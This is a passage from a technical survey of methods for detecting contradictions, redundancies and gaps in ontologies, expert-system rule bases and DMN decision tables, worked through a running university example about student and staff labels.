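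OWL treats whatever the data leave out as unknown. Cara's original record doesn't list Staff or rule it out, so the reasoner can add it. SHACL instead tests the data as they stand. The shape `sh:targetSubjectsOf teaches ; sh:class Staff` selects everyone with a teaching entry and checks that the data list them as Staff. It reports Cara even without a disjointness declaration. It would also report Ben if nobody had entered his Staff label, although he is an ordinary lecturer.

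The result also depends on whether inference has already run. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a working draft of the successor to the 2017 standard, does not require a SHACL program to carry out full inference, but permits it to work on data that include inferred statements. Suppose the records say only that Cara is a student who teaches and that Ben teaches, and the domain axiom is in force:

| Shape | Before inference | After inference |
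|---|---|---|
| Everyone who teaches must be Staff | Reports Cara and Ben | Reports nobody |
| No Student may be Staff | Reports nobody | Reports Cara |

Inference adds the label that the upper shape checks for, so that shape can no longer detect Cara afterwards. The lower shape can detect Cara only once the label has been added. If a maintainer runs both shapes at the same stage, one of them will always miss Cara.

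Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, call a case like Cara's a mismatch if only the strict reading of the data rejects it, and a contradiction if OWL would reject it too. To measure the drawbacks of the strict reading, they had seven language models answer 210 questions about UniProt, a protein database, three times each by writing database queries. A program then tested the queries and their results against UniProt's published ontology, using its axioms as constraints. It flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the correct ones. Tests based on domains, and on the corresponding axioms for a property's values, did no better than flagging answers at random. Two annotators examined a sample of the false alarms and traced most of them to terms that the ontology did not declare, and most of the rest to the strict reading. The experiment shows that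 axioms written for inference can make poor tests, but its percentages don't carry over to edited rules because it tested queries.

### Why an ontology in EL is never inconsistent

Many medical ontologies are based on EL, a small description logic. EL has concept names, "and", a concept that covers everything, and descriptions such as "something that teaches a course". It has no "not" and no way to say that two concepts exclude each other. Bednarczyk (2019) notes in *Statistical EL is ExpTime-complete* that every ontology in EL is consistent.

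Statements in EL can never contradict one another, and a situation with a single object is enough to prove it. If the object belongs to every concept and is related to itself by every relation, it fits every description that EL can express, so every statement of the form "all Cs are Ds" is true. The object is a student, a member of staff, a hand and a hospital all at once, and no EL statement rules this out. A consistency check in EL therefore always passes, whatever the author wrote. Modelling errors can still show up as strange classifications, such as the finger amputations filed under amputation of the upper limb, but a person has to notice them.

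A negative-sounding name doesn't make a relation incompatible with its opposite. *A New Tractable Description Logic under Categorical Semantics* (Le Duc and Brieulle, 2025) points to terms such as "absence_of" in SNOMED CT. A reasoner treats "absence_of" like any other relation, with no connection to "has_part". An ontology could describe a patient as having both a spleen and an absence of a spleen, and the reasoner would not report a contradiction.

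Ontology developers gave up negation to make reasoning faster. Reasoning in EL takes polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the ontology's size. Allowing "not" in front of concept names makes checking consistency ExpTime-complete, so the time can grow exponentially in the worst case. This is because an author can use "not" to express "or" indirectly, and the reasoner may then have to work through many combinations of cases.

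Disjointness requires much less computation. To declare Student and Staff disjoint, a developer adds only one concept, which has no members, and a statement that anything both Student and Staff belongs to it. Reasoning still takes polynomial time, so speed is not a reason to leave such declarations out. Le Duc and Brieulle report that biomedical ontologies often contain these pairwise declarations.

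### How many errors the declarations expose

The largest count comes from Wikidata, a public knowledge base that anyone can edit. In *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024) found statements that made 7,027 pairs of classes disjoint. Wikidata stores these statements as ordinary data and does not enforce them. In August 2024, only 51 of the pairs had a class that fell under both members, but these accounted for 86,042 violations by classes and almost ten million by individual items.

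Most of these violations were repetitions. "Bow" fell under both "gun" and "draft weapon", and its 26 subclasses inherited the clash. Doğan and Patel-Schneider therefore counted only the most general offending classes, which left 14,480 violations. About three quarters of those came from a single mistake. Editors had used "gene" both for a sequence of bases, which is abstract information, and for a physical molecule. The number of violations is therefore a poor estimate of the number of mistakes, which Doğan and Patel-Schneider put at no more than 3,728.

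Declarations about classes high in the hierarchy catch far more violations, because every subclass inherits them. In Wikidata, the declaration that nothing can be both an "abstract entity" and a "concrete object" caught 13,520 of the 14,480 classes found in violation. Most of the other declarations concern classes as narrow as "first Monday of the month".

*Towards semantic interoperability* found a similar concentration after merging the ontologies of the OBO Foundry, a biomedical collection. Every class that could have no members fell under two or more classes declared disjoint. Removing one "is a kind of" statement repaired 599 of them, and removing another repaired 37. Without the disjointness declarations, those two statements would have caused no visible trouble. *Uberon, an integrative multi-species anatomy ontology* describes an ontology with 410 disjointness constraints and another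 751 stating that two body structures share no parts. The paper reports that many of the constraints for the nervous system helped fix mistakes, but gives no count.

Writing so many declarations by hand is tedious, and some ontologies have very few. DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia, had 23 explicit ones, such as the declaration that nothing is both a fish and a mammal. *Enriching Ontologies with Disjointness Axioms using Large Language Models* (2024) tried using language models to propose more. *Ontology Learning with LLMs* (2025) benchmarks how well such models identify axioms. A model may identify axioms well without exposing any errors, since a correct declaration reveals an error only if the knowledge base violates it.

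In Orzechowski and colleagues' experiment, disjointness declarations flagged no answers beyond those that other kinds of axiom already flagged. UniProt's own ontology declares seven disjoint pairs, and a language model that wrote alternative ontologies from a summary of the data, with the names masked, added between 73 and 759. UniProt contained no item in two disjoint classes, so there was little for these declarations to catch. The checker also used domain axioms as tests, which catch many of the same cases. An OWL reasoner rejects nothing on the basis of a domain axiom alone, so the same declarations could matter much more there.

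### Constraints that reject legitimate cases

Preece and colleagues' standard example of an impermissible set is a person who is male and pregnant. This constraint would reject correct records at a hospital that treats pregnant transgender men. Le Duc and Brieulle suggest defining renal agenesis, a condition in which a kidney fails to develop, so that a patient who has it cannot have any kidneys, but most people with the condition are missing only one. Wikidata divides vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft with no overlap, so a seaplane cannot be classed as both an aircraft and a watercraft.

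A program can draw false conclusions if it assumes that classes are disjoint unless it has information to the contrary. *Applying the Closed World Assumption to SUMO-based FOL Ontologies* (2018) gives an example from SUMO, a large general-purpose ontology. Under this assumption, Beverage and Water become disjoint, so drinking water is no longer a beverage.

If Cara is a teaching assistant, the ban on being both Student and Staff is also too strict. In OWL or a logic program, her record alone can prevent the system from giving useful answers about anyone, whereas in SHACL it adds a line to a report. W3C's SHACL standard also lets authors downgrade a constraint to a warning or switch it off, for instance when they have imported it from people whose assumptions they don't share. But switching off this ban to accommodate Cara would also hide any student listed as Staff through a data-entry error.

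Constraints on findings can also cause the opposite problem by hiding a real contradiction. For example, declaring Enrolled and Teacher incompatible lets rule 5 pass the check. If some students do teach, the registrar will eventually enter someone like Cara, who is both. Unless the entry form enforces the same constraint, the engine will accept the record and conclude both Student and Staff.

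## Comparing a new rule with each existing rule

The easiest way to check a new rule is to compare it with each existing rule and see whether both could apply to the same case but give different results. This works even before the inference engine is finished. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe wrote a checking program for ONCOCIN, a system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients receiving experimental treatments. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982) describes the program, to which Preece and colleagues trace many features of later checking programs.

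Each ONCOCIN rule sets one value, such as the dose of a drug, in a stated context, such as that drug within a particular combination of drugs. Its author also classes it as an initial, normal or default rule. The engine tries the three classes in that order and stops at the first rule that applies. The checker works as follows:

1. Group the rules that set the same value in the same context.
2. Collect every condition that the rules in a group mention, and list all combinations of the values those conditions can take.
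3. Beside each combination, enter the rules that apply and the value each one gives.
4. Search the finished table for errors.

It looks for four patterns:

- **Conflict:** two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
- **Redundancy:** two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- **Subsumption:** two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other already covers all its cases.
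- **Missing rule:** a situation calls for a result and no rule supplies one.

### Eight combinations for one drug

Suwa and colleagues demonstrate the checker on rules for the dose of cytoxan in a drug combination called CVP, after someone had added one rule and deleted another. The rules depend on whether the patient's blood counts are good enough to avoid a dose reduction, the number of the treatment cycle, and the number of cycles since significant radiation. Both numbers could be any integer, but the rules mention only the value 1, so the checker reduces each to "1" or "other". Three conditions with two values each give eight combinations.

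| Combination | Blood counts good? | First cycle? | First cycle since radiation? | Rules that apply | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | yes | yes | 80, 76 (default) | none |
| C2 | no | yes | yes | 667, 67 | redundancy |
| C3 | yes | yes | no | 76 (default) | none |
| C4 | no | yes | no | none | missing rule |
| C5 | yes | no | yes | 82, 76 (default) | none |
| C6 | no | no | yes | 600, 69 | conflict |
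| C7 | yes | no | no | 76 (default) | none |
| C8 | no | no | no | none | missing rule |

In C6, Rule 600 sets the dose at the previous dose or 250 mg per square metre of body surface, whichever is lower. Rule 69 also takes the poor blood counts into account and reduces the dose. ONCOCIN would have used whichever rule it tried first, and its output would not have shown that the two disagreed. Rule 600 probably contains the mistake, because it sets exactly the dose that Rule 82 sets for patients with good counts, but an oncologist has to determine this because the checker can't.

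Rules 80 and 76 also give different doses for the same patient in C1. The checker does not report this because Rule 76 is a default, and the engine reaches it only if every normal rule has failed. Rule 76 mentions only the blood counts, so it applies in all four combinations where those counts are good. No default covers the other four, which is why the two gaps appear there. For C4, the checker drafts the missing rule in English and leaves the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

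### What the checker found in use

Suwa and colleagues ran the program periodically while they were building ONCOCIN's rule base. It found situations that the oncology expert had overlooked, as well as conflicts and redundancies. These conflicts and redundancies usually arose because someone had given a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table. Once, the program proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no medical sense. While discussing it, the team realised that several yes/no conditions were really alternative values of a single condition. The engineers and oncologists found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules. The paper doesn't report how many errors or false alarms the program produced, so it supports the claim that the checker was useful but gives no basis for estimating how much it caught.

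Suwa and colleagues regard conflict as the only two-rule pattern that is certainly an error. If an engine stops at the first successful rule, the only danger of redundancy is that someone may edit just one copy. But an engine that adds up evidence will count the same evidence twice if two rules are redundant. In such an engine, an expert may use subsumption deliberately so that the more specific rule adds a little extra weight. The checker leaves these decisions to people, and Suwa and colleagues wanted it to record people's reasons so that later checks would not raise the same false alarms.

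Subsumption can still lead a maintainer to a serious mistake. UT Austin's *Rule Subsumption* gives a case from SACON, a program that advised engineers on structural analysis. Three of its rules identified metal fatigue as a concern, each from a level of stress and a number of loading cycles. The higher the stress, the fewer cycles a rule required. Someone added a version of the lowest-stress rule that omitted the condition on cycles. That rule subsumed the other three because it diagnosed fatigue at any stress above the lowest threshold, however few times the load was applied.

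TEIRESIAS, an earlier program for the medical rule base MYCIN, looked for forgotten conditions directly. It recorded which conditions the existing rules used to reach each kind of conclusion. When someone added a rule that lacked one of the conditions recorded for its kind of conclusion, TEIRESIAS suggested adding it. ONCOCIN's checker doesn't assume that a new rule needs the same conditions as similar rules, and Rule 76 shows why a rule can correctly omit some.

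### CHECK and the number of comparisons

Lockheed's CHECK program, which Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1985) introduced in *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*, compares the text of the rules and doesn't list situations. Preece and colleagues describe three tables, each with a row and a column for every rule:

- The "if-if" table compares the conditions of two rules and records whether they are the same, different, or one a subset of the other.
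- The "then-then" table does the same for their conclusions, and also records conclusions that conflict.
- The "then-if" table marks each place where one rule's conclusion is a condition of another.

Suppose a maintainer at the university forgets a condition and writes "Student gives Undergraduate". The new rule subsumes rule 2 ("Student without a BSc gives Undergraduate") because it has the same conclusion and fewer conditions. Its conclusion also conflicts with that of rule 3 ("Student with a BSc gives GraduateStudent"), and its only condition, Student, is one of rule 3's. Both reports result from the missing BSc condition.

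The "then-if" table also shows loops. If someone adds "Student gives Enrolled", rule 1 leads from Enrolled to Student and the new rule leads back to Enrolled.

Each of n rules can be paired with n−1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n−1)/2 pairs to compare. Five rules make ten pairs. XCON's 10,129 rules make about 51 million, but adding one rule would require only 10,129 comparisons, because the old pairs have not changed.

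A full table of situations can grow much faster. With p conditions that can each take m values, the table has m<sup>p</sup> rows, so twenty yes/no conditions need more than a million. ONCOCIN's contexts kept the groups small, but not every rule base divides so well. Preece and colleagues had two rule bases, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90% of the rules set the same attribute, so grouping would have left almost all the rules in one table.

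In a later article, *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (1987), the Lockheed team reported using CHECK on a wide variety of knowledge bases. Preece and colleagues object that the papers on CHECK show none of those uses, so there is even less evidence about its performance than for ONCOCIN's checker.

### Rule 5 with one attribute or two labels

Whether ONCOCIN's method catches the clash between rules 1 and 5 depends on how the university writes its conclusions. Suppose the university uses one attribute, Status, for Student or Staff, and another for the level of study. Rules 1 and 5 both set Status, so the checker puts them in the same group. Their three conditions are membership, enrolment and teaching, which give eight combinations of true and false. When all three are true, rule 1 gives Student and rule 5 gives Staff, so the checker reports a conflict. This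 combination describes Cara, and the checker finds it even if nobody at the university had thought of such a person.

It also lists five combinations without a rule. Two describe enrolled people who are not members, which the university's constraint rules out. Two describe outsiders, who may not need a status. The last describes a member who neither enrols nor teaches, like the retired professor whom the university's rules don't cover.

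Suppose that Student and Staff are separate yes/no labels, as in the original rules. Rule 1 sets one and rule 5 sets the other, so the checker puts the two rules in different tables and never compares them. The ban on being both Student and Staff doesn't change this unless the grouping step uses it, for instance by putting rules with mutually exclusive conclusions in the same table.

Making too many labels values of one attribute causes the opposite problem, false conflicts. To illustrate ONCOCIN's checker, Preece and colleagues make Student, Undergraduate, GraduateStudent and Staff all values of Status. The check then lists conflicts between the rule for Student and the rules for Undergraduate and GraduateStudent, although every undergraduate is a student.

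Their survey describes ONCOCIN's conflict test more narrowly than Suwa and colleagues do. According to the survey, the checker finds a conflict only if one rule's conditions include all of the other's. It would then miss the conflict between rules 1 and 5, even with a single Status attribute, because only rule 1 mentions enrolment and only rule 5 mentions teaching. Suwa and colleagues require only that both rules can apply in some situation, and a table of all combinations will contain that situation. The survey's own example supports the wider reading, because it counts "UniversityMember and Enrolled give Student" as conflicting with "Enrolled without a BSc gives Undergraduate", although each rule has a condition that the other lacks.

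At least as the survey describes CHECK, it would miss rule 5 in either notation. Its "if-if" table would record the conditions of rules 1 and 5 only as "different" and would not show that one person can satisfy both.

A modern version of the test avoids both the enormous table and the comparison of wording. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, join the conditions of two rules to whatever is known about possible inputs. They give the combined formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. For rules 1 and 5, the formula requires that

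- anyone enrolled is a member;
- this person is a member and enrolled (rule 1);
- this person is a member and teaches (rule 5).

The solver can satisfy all of this with an enrolled member who teaches, so the rules overlap. If a constraint barred enrolled people from teaching, the solver would find no solution. Like ONCOCIN's checker, the method needs a statement that the two results are incompatible, and it compares only two rules at a time. Finding contradictions that arise only when several rules combine requires a different method.

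Siala and colleagues applied the test to rules that programs had learned from data. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, an average of about 50% could apply to the same input when the rules came from the learning tool Orange, and 99% when they came from another tool, Boomer. Boomer overlaps its rules on purpose, because it combines many weak predictions into a more accurate one. Some of the overlaps may also involve inputs that never occur, because the constraints on the input were minimal. They excluded a length that is both 17 and over 30, for example, but not combinations that are impossible for reasons specific to the subject. The percentages are no guide to hand-written rules, but they show that a readable set of rules can still depend heavily on how the program settles disagreements.

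### Decision tables with ranges of numbers

Many companies now write business rules as decision tables in the DMN (Decision Model and Notation) standard. Each row is a rule, with columns for the inputs and the result. The table's hit policy determines what the engine does when several rows apply. *Semantics, Analysis and Simplification of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2018) defines what makes a table correct under each policy.

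| Hit policy | Meaning | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Only one row may apply | Any overlap |
| Any | Several rows may apply if they agree | Overlapping rows with different results |
| Priority | The row with the highest priority wins | A row that a higher-priority row always overrides |
| First | The first row that applies wins | A row that an earlier row always overrides |

Policies that rank the rows do the same work as ONCOCIN's default rules, turning some apparent conflicts into exceptions.

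Earlier algorithms had difficulty with numerical ranges. If one rule covered amounts from 151 to 300 and another covered 200 to 250, someone first had to split them into ranges that did not overlap, and with several numerical columns the table could grow exponentially. Calvanese and colleagues instead treat each rule as a box. With two inputs, such as annual income and loan size, the box is a rectangle, and each further column adds a dimension. Two rules overlap if their ranges overlap in every column. In one example, two rules both apply to incomes between 500 and 1,000 with loans between 250 and 750, and no rule covers an income of 200 with a loan of 1,000.

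To find overlaps, the program compares the boxes in pairs and then collects the largest groups in which every rule overlaps every other. To find gaps, it works through the columns:

1. Sort all the points at which a rule's range begins or ends in the first column. Between two neighbouring points, the same rules are available whatever the exact value.
2. For each such stretch, keep only the rules that cover it and repeat the procedure with the next column.
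3. If no rule remains for some stretch, report a gap.
4. Merge neighbouring gaps that are identical in all other columns.

Calvanese and colleagues tested this on 21 tables built from records of 235,629 loans issued in 2014. They trained decision trees to predict each loan's credit grade and turned every path through a tree into a rule. The tables had roughly 500, 1,000 or 1,500 rules and 3 to 15 columns, with no overlaps or gaps. They then widened one entry in a tenth of the rules to create overlaps, and narrowed entries in the same way to create gaps.

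The search for overlaps took about a tenth of a second for 499 rules with three columns. The slowest run, a search for gaps among 1,514 rules with 15 columns, took almost twelve minutes, but when the team altered 15% of the rules, the largest tables took more than an hour. The number of columns affected the running time more than the number of rules did, much as expected from m<sup>p</sup>.

The length of the reports also matters, because a person has to read them. In a table of 1,527 rules with 13 columns, the team had widened only about 150 entries, yet this created 589 groups of overlapping rules. When the team imitated the reporting style of Signavio, a commercial editor, they got 1,652,964 overlap reports for the same table, because that style lists subsets of each group separately and can repeat them. The experiment measured speed and report length on artificial errors, but did not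 test whether people repair real tables better with the shorter list.

### Overlap warnings in current tools

*A Tool for the Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Laurson and Maggi, 2016) added these checks to an open-source editor, and several rule products now have similar checks. In a sample report from Drools, a rule engine, two rules overlap for one range of inputs. Drools labels the overlap as information, but it also reports an error because one of the rules always overrides the other.

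Hit policies can also hide a conflict. Drools' *DMN DT Analysis debug mode for Gaps/Overlaps*, a feature request, says that the program calculates overlaps but shows them to users only for Unique and Any tables. Suppose the university puts rules 1 and 5 in a Unique table. The checker warns that both apply to Cara. If a maintainer then changes the policy to First, with rule 1 at the top, the warning disappears and Cara is a Student. The university may want this, but if Cara is also an employee, payroll no longer finds the Staff label.

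A clean report may also mean that the tool did not check the table. Trisotech's *Model Validation* states that its analysis covers only Unique, Any and Priority tables, and skips tables whose entries use a more general kind of test. Some tools run the analysis only in the editor, where a maintainer must open each file and start it by hand. Mortari's *DMN Decision Table Analysis integrated in Maven and Kogito* proposed that Drools run it whenever developers build the software. Red6's open-source checker *dmn-check* (2017, last updated in January 2026) has plugins for two common build tools.

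*Context-Aware Verification of DMN* says that most of these checkers look at each table in isolation, and argues for including the model's other tables and background knowledge about the subject. The university's constraint on enrolment is an example of such knowledge. Without it, a checker reports two gaps for people who cannot exist. Blueriq, another rule product, can analyse several tables as if they were one. In an example from its documentation, a row for values below 40 in one table overlaps with a row for values below 25 in another. Checking each table separately would miss this overlap.

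Language models can also draft these tables, and a complete check can then screen their drafts. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a rule base for EU Regulation 261/2004, on compensation for air passengers. The checking program rejected one draft because it used expressions that the table cells did not allow. A proposed change to the rules corrected all six failing cases, broke no others and passed human review.

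Rules written in ordinary prose can also be compared in pairs. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) examines written instructions for an AI assistant. It counts two rules as inconsistent if they have equal authority and some possible situation triggers both, but no behaviour could satisfy both. The equal-authority condition excludes pairs in which one rule takes precedence, just as Rule 76 does not conflict with Rule 80 because it is a default. But prose has no fixed list of conditions to tabulate, so a language model has to judge whether such a situation exists.

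## Checking chains of rules for contradictions

Comparing rules in pairs does not show how their conditions come to hold, so a program also has to trace each conclusion back to the findings that produce it. Suppose the library lets undergraduates borrow ten books and graduate students twenty. These rules conflict only if one person can be both an Undergraduate and a GraduateStudent. The two have not been declared exclusive, but no one can be both, because every chain of rules leading to Undergraduate requires having no BSc and the only chain leading to GraduateStudent requires having one. Tracing also exposes contradictions that appear only after several steps of reasoning.

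### Four families of anomaly

Preece and colleagues sort the patterns worth looking for into four families, defined by what the whole rule base does with permitted inputs. A final conclusion is one the developers have declared as output.

| Family | Definition | Example at the university |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Removing a rule changes no final conclusion for any permitted input | Rules 2 and 4 label the same people Undergraduate |
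| Ambivalence | Some permitted input leads to a forbidden combination of conclusions | Rules 1 and 5 make Cara both Student and Staff |
| Circularity | A chain of rules leads back to its own start | "Student gives Enrolled" would form a loop with rule 1 |
| Deficiency | Some permitted input leads to no final conclusion | A retired professor who neither enrols nor teaches gets no label |

An anomaly can be a sign of a deeper error, and the obvious repair may be the wrong one. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, describe a NASA program that diagnosed faults in an astronaut's manoeuvring unit. One of its rules required a setting called "aah" to be off and a gyro to be on, a combination that a constraint ruled out. The rule could never fire, so it counted as redundant, and deleting it would have changed no output. But the rule's author had meant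 to write "aah on", and deleting the rule would have left the program unable to make the diagnosis the rule was meant to make.

Other anomalies need no repair. Preece and Shinghal ran their own checking program, COVER, on a fault-finding system at Bell Canada. It reported a missing rule for the case in which a fuse had not blown but the user had replaced it. The system asked about a replacement only after a fuse had blown, so the case never arose. COVER could not detect that the case was impossible because that information was in the order of the questions.

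### How KB-Reducer computes labels

Ginsberg wrote KB-Reducer at AT&T Bell Laboratories. He took the central idea from Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system of 1986, which works out the sets of assumptions under which each statement holds. In a rule base, the assumptions are findings. An environment is a minimal set of findings from which a given conclusion follows, and the conclusion's label is the list of all its environments. KB-Reducer works as follows:

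1. Arrange the rules in levels. A rule whose conditions are all findings is at level 0. Any other rule is one level above the highest rule it depends on.
2. Take the rules in order of level. In each rule, replace every condition that is itself a conclusion with the environments in its label. If several conditions have alternatives, form every combination.
3. Delete the combinations that the constraints forbid and those that contain a smaller combination. If the constraints forbid them all, report that the rule can never fire.
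4. Add the remaining combinations to the label of the rule's conclusion, and again delete any that contain a smaller one.
5. Compare this label with the label of every conclusion that may not occur together with it.

At the university, rules 1, 4 and 5 are at level 0 because they use only findings. Rules 2 and 3 need Student, so they are at level 1. For rule 3 ("Student with a BSc gives GraduateStudent"), the program replaces Student with UniversityMember and Enrolled, then adds the BSc.

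| Conclusion | Rule | Findings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 1 | UniversityMember, Enrolled |
| Undergraduate | 4 | Enrolled, no BSc |
| Undergraduate | 2 | UniversityMember, Enrolled, no BSc (deleted in step 4) |
| GraduateStudent | 3 | UniversityMember, Enrolled, BSc |
| Staff | 5 | UniversityMember, Teacher |

Step 4 deletes rule 2's entry because that entry contains everything in rule 4's entry and more. Preece and colleagues keep both entries in their version of the table, although a label should hold only minimal sets.

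No one may be both Student and Staff, so KB-Reducer joins their environments and gets UniversityMember, Enrolled and Teacher. The constraint on enrolment allows this combination, since it excludes only enrolled people who are not members. KB-Reducer therefore reports a potential contradiction, along with the rules and findings responsible. The three findings apply to Cara, but they do not include a BSc, because the contradiction occurs with or without one. A maintainer can ask the registrar whether such people exist.

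KB-Reducer reports a plain "contradiction" if one of the two environments contains the other. Suppose the proposed rule had been "UniversityMember, Enrolled and Teacher give Staff". Its environment would contain the one for Student, so everybody it labelled Staff would also be a Student. Rule 5 at least works for Ben, who teaches without being enrolled. Williamson and Dahl describe a version of KB-Reducer for rules with equations at the aircraft manufacturer Boeing. They kept this narrower test even though the general one covers it. The inconsistencies the narrower test found tended to be the most troublesome.

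A rule may also require a conclusion to be false. Suppose the library gives guest cards to members who are not Students. KB-Reducer negates the label for Student, which requires both membership and enrolment, to get "not UniversityMember or not Enrolled". Since a guest card also requires membership, only "UniversityMember, not Enrolled" remains. The original KB-Reducer treats a finding as false if it is missing from the input. Boeing's version uses standard negation, so a blank enrolment field would not be enough for a guest card. The check has to treat blanks as the engine does, or its results will be for a different program from the one in use.

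### Why rule 2 or rule 4 is redundant

Once KB-Reducer has computed all the labels, it keeps each rule that is the only source of some environment and reports the others as redundant. The 1988 version made mistakes in this step because its result depended on the order in which it computed the labels. Ginsberg and Williamson published a different procedure the following year.

Rule 2 contributes nothing to the minimised label for Undergraduate, so the university could delete it without changing any output. Rule 4 is redundant only because the constraint on enrolment makes every enrolled person a member, so rules 1 and 2 already cover everyone it labels. Williamson and Dahl's definition of an environment accounts for this constraint by considering only permitted inputs. UniversityMember is then unnecessary in rule 2's entry, and rules 2 and 4 supply the same environment. The maintainer can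 delete either one, but deleting both would stop the knowledge base from labelling anyone an undergraduate.

This assumes that every record shows whether the person is a member. If a clerk leaves that field blank, rule 4 still labels an enrolled person who has no BSc, but rule 1 does not fire, so rule 2 cannot fire either.

### Ten hours for 570 rules

KB-Reducer took ten hours of processor time to check 570 rules on a 1980s Texas Instruments workstation, and generated 35,000 environments. Preece and colleagues find this acceptable because the program can run unattended. Such a long check is less acceptable to someone waiting to enter the next rule. Users of Project Halo, a later effort to let subject experts build knowledge bases themselves, rejected slow checks.

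After an edit, the program should need to recompute only the labels the edit affects. Rule 5 creates a label for Staff, and no other rule uses Staff as a condition, so the program needs to compute only one new label and compare it with Student's. Changing rule 1 would require more work, because the labels for Undergraduate and GraduateStudent both depend on Student. Williamson and Dahl were still developing a version that would save the old labels and update them in this way.

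Ginsberg acknowledged that any method guaranteed to find every potential contradiction must be intractable in the worst case. For KB-Reducer, the usual upper bound is 3<sup>n</sup> environments for n findings, since an environment can require a finding to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. Ginsberg argued that this would rarely matter, because people would have to write an impractically large rule base to distinguish so many cases. Preece and colleagues give the example of 25 findings, which they say would take several million rules. But 3<sup>25</sup> is about 850 billion, so by Ginsberg's reasoning the worst case would be even less likely.

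The argument fails because different environments can share rules. Suppose a degree has n course requirements, and students can meet each one by exam or by essay. Each requirement needs two rules, such as "LogicExam gives LogicCredit" and "LogicEssay gives LogicCredit". One more rule awards the degree to anyone with all the credits. That makes 2n + 1 rules, but a student chooses between exam and essay n times, so there are 2<sup>n</sup> ways to earn the degree.

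| Requirements | Rules | Environments for the degree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 21 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 41 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 61 | 1,073,741,824 |

Minimising doesn't shorten this list. Every environment contains exactly one of the two findings for each requirement, so no environment contains another. At the rate of the ten-hour run, the 41 rules would take about 300 hours, although a person could read them in a few minutes.

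Boeing's experience is also evidence against using the number of rules to predict how long an analysis takes. Williamson and Dahl analysed one knowledge base of 123 rules in just over five minutes, while another with 156 rules took about 120 hours. On most of the knowledge bases they tried, the program bogged down while computing labels, before it had started looking for errors. Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, reports that none of Boeing's applications reached the theoretical worst case. That is compatible with Williamson and Dahl's account, because an analysis can become too slow to use long before it reaches 3<sup>n</sup>.

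Williamson and Dahl found two ways to get partial results. One was to interrupt the computation and check only the rules processed so far, which typically covered about two thirds of a knowledge base that the full analysis could not handle. The other was to select a few conclusions and extract every rule that contributed to them. A contradiction found among some of the rules is also present in the full set, but a partial check that finds none does not rule out contradictions involving the omitted rules.

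### Working backwards from the forbidden pair

Lockheed's EVA starts from each declared ban and tries to prove that all the forbidden conclusions can hold together. Whenever it reaches a finding, it assumes that the user has supplied it. For the ban on being both Student and Staff, the search runs as follows:

1. To prove Student, use rule 1, which needs UniversityMember and Enrolled. Both are findings, so assume them.
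2. To prove Staff, use rule 5, which needs UniversityMember and Teacher. The first is already assumed, so add Teacher.
3. Report the assumptions: UniversityMember, Enrolled and Teacher.

EVA's developers call the resulting proof a proof residue. It gives the same description of Cara as KB-Reducer does. KB-Reducer computes all the labels in one pass and can use them for every ban, while EVA starts a separate search for each ban. Only one ban mentions Staff, so one search is enough to check rule 5.

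Working backwards can also avoid listing a million environments. If the university forbids awarding a degree to anyone with unpaid fees, EVA needs to find only one way of earning the degree to show that the rules can violate the ban. If no violation is possible, however, EVA may have to try every combination to establish that. Preece and colleagues point out that EVA's methods are intractable in the worst case too.

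To test whether a rule is redundant, EVA removes it, assumes that its conditions hold for some unnamed person, and tries to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. The result for rule 2 differs from KB-Reducer's. EVA could use rule 4 to derive Undergraduate for a Student without a BSc only if that person were Enrolled, and no rule establishes that students are enrolled. The proof fails, so rule 2 is not redundant by this test. Rule 4 is redundant if the prover may use the constraint on enrolment.

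The difference matters when choosing which rule to delete. Rule 2 is redundant only while enrolment is the sole way to become a Student. If the university deleted it and later made exchange visitors Students without enrolling them, visitors without a BSc would not become Undergraduates. Deleting rule 4 carries no such risk, because rule 4 follows from rules 1 and 2 and the constraint, whatever other rules people add. Deleting it would also have prevented the part-time student Eve from remaining an Undergraduate after a change to rule 1 stopped her from being a Student.

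There is little evidence of how EVA performed in practice. In the papers they surveyed, Preece and colleagues found only toy examples and some tests on artificially generated knowledge bases, and they could not always tell which features Lockheed had finished. In a later survey, Preece reported that Lockheed had stopped developing EVA and that nobody was using it, partly because it was hard to move to other computers.

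### How COVER searches for missing cases

COVER also works backwards from final conclusions that the user selects, and compares the resulting environments much as KB-Reducer does. Its main innovation was to search for deficiency, which KB-Reducer does not do. ONCOCIN's checker listed every combination of values in a table, but COVER checks fewer because it combines only items that existing rules link and tries small combinations first. If a small combination is missing, it skips all the larger ones that contain it.

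Preece and colleagues tried this on a knowledge base with 162 rules and 16 attributes, each with six possible values. A full table would need 6<sup>16</sup> rows, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>. (They print 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, which is 6<sup>17</sup>.) COVER generated 168,000 combinations, roughly one for every 17 million rows. For a second knowledge base, with 49 attributes of three values each, it generated 11,000 combinations, while a full table would need 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> rows.

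Part of this saving comes from not checking some possible gaps. If no rule yet links a student's age to the type of course, COVER may never report that the university needs a rule for minors on laboratory courses. Preece and colleagues defend the restriction because checking every combination would produce many meaningless reports.

Short reports can also be too broad, as one of their own examples shows. It uses three rules that differ from those of the running example:

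- Enrolled without a BSc gives Undergraduate.
- Not enrolled, with a BSc, gives Staff.
- BSc and Teaches give Professor.
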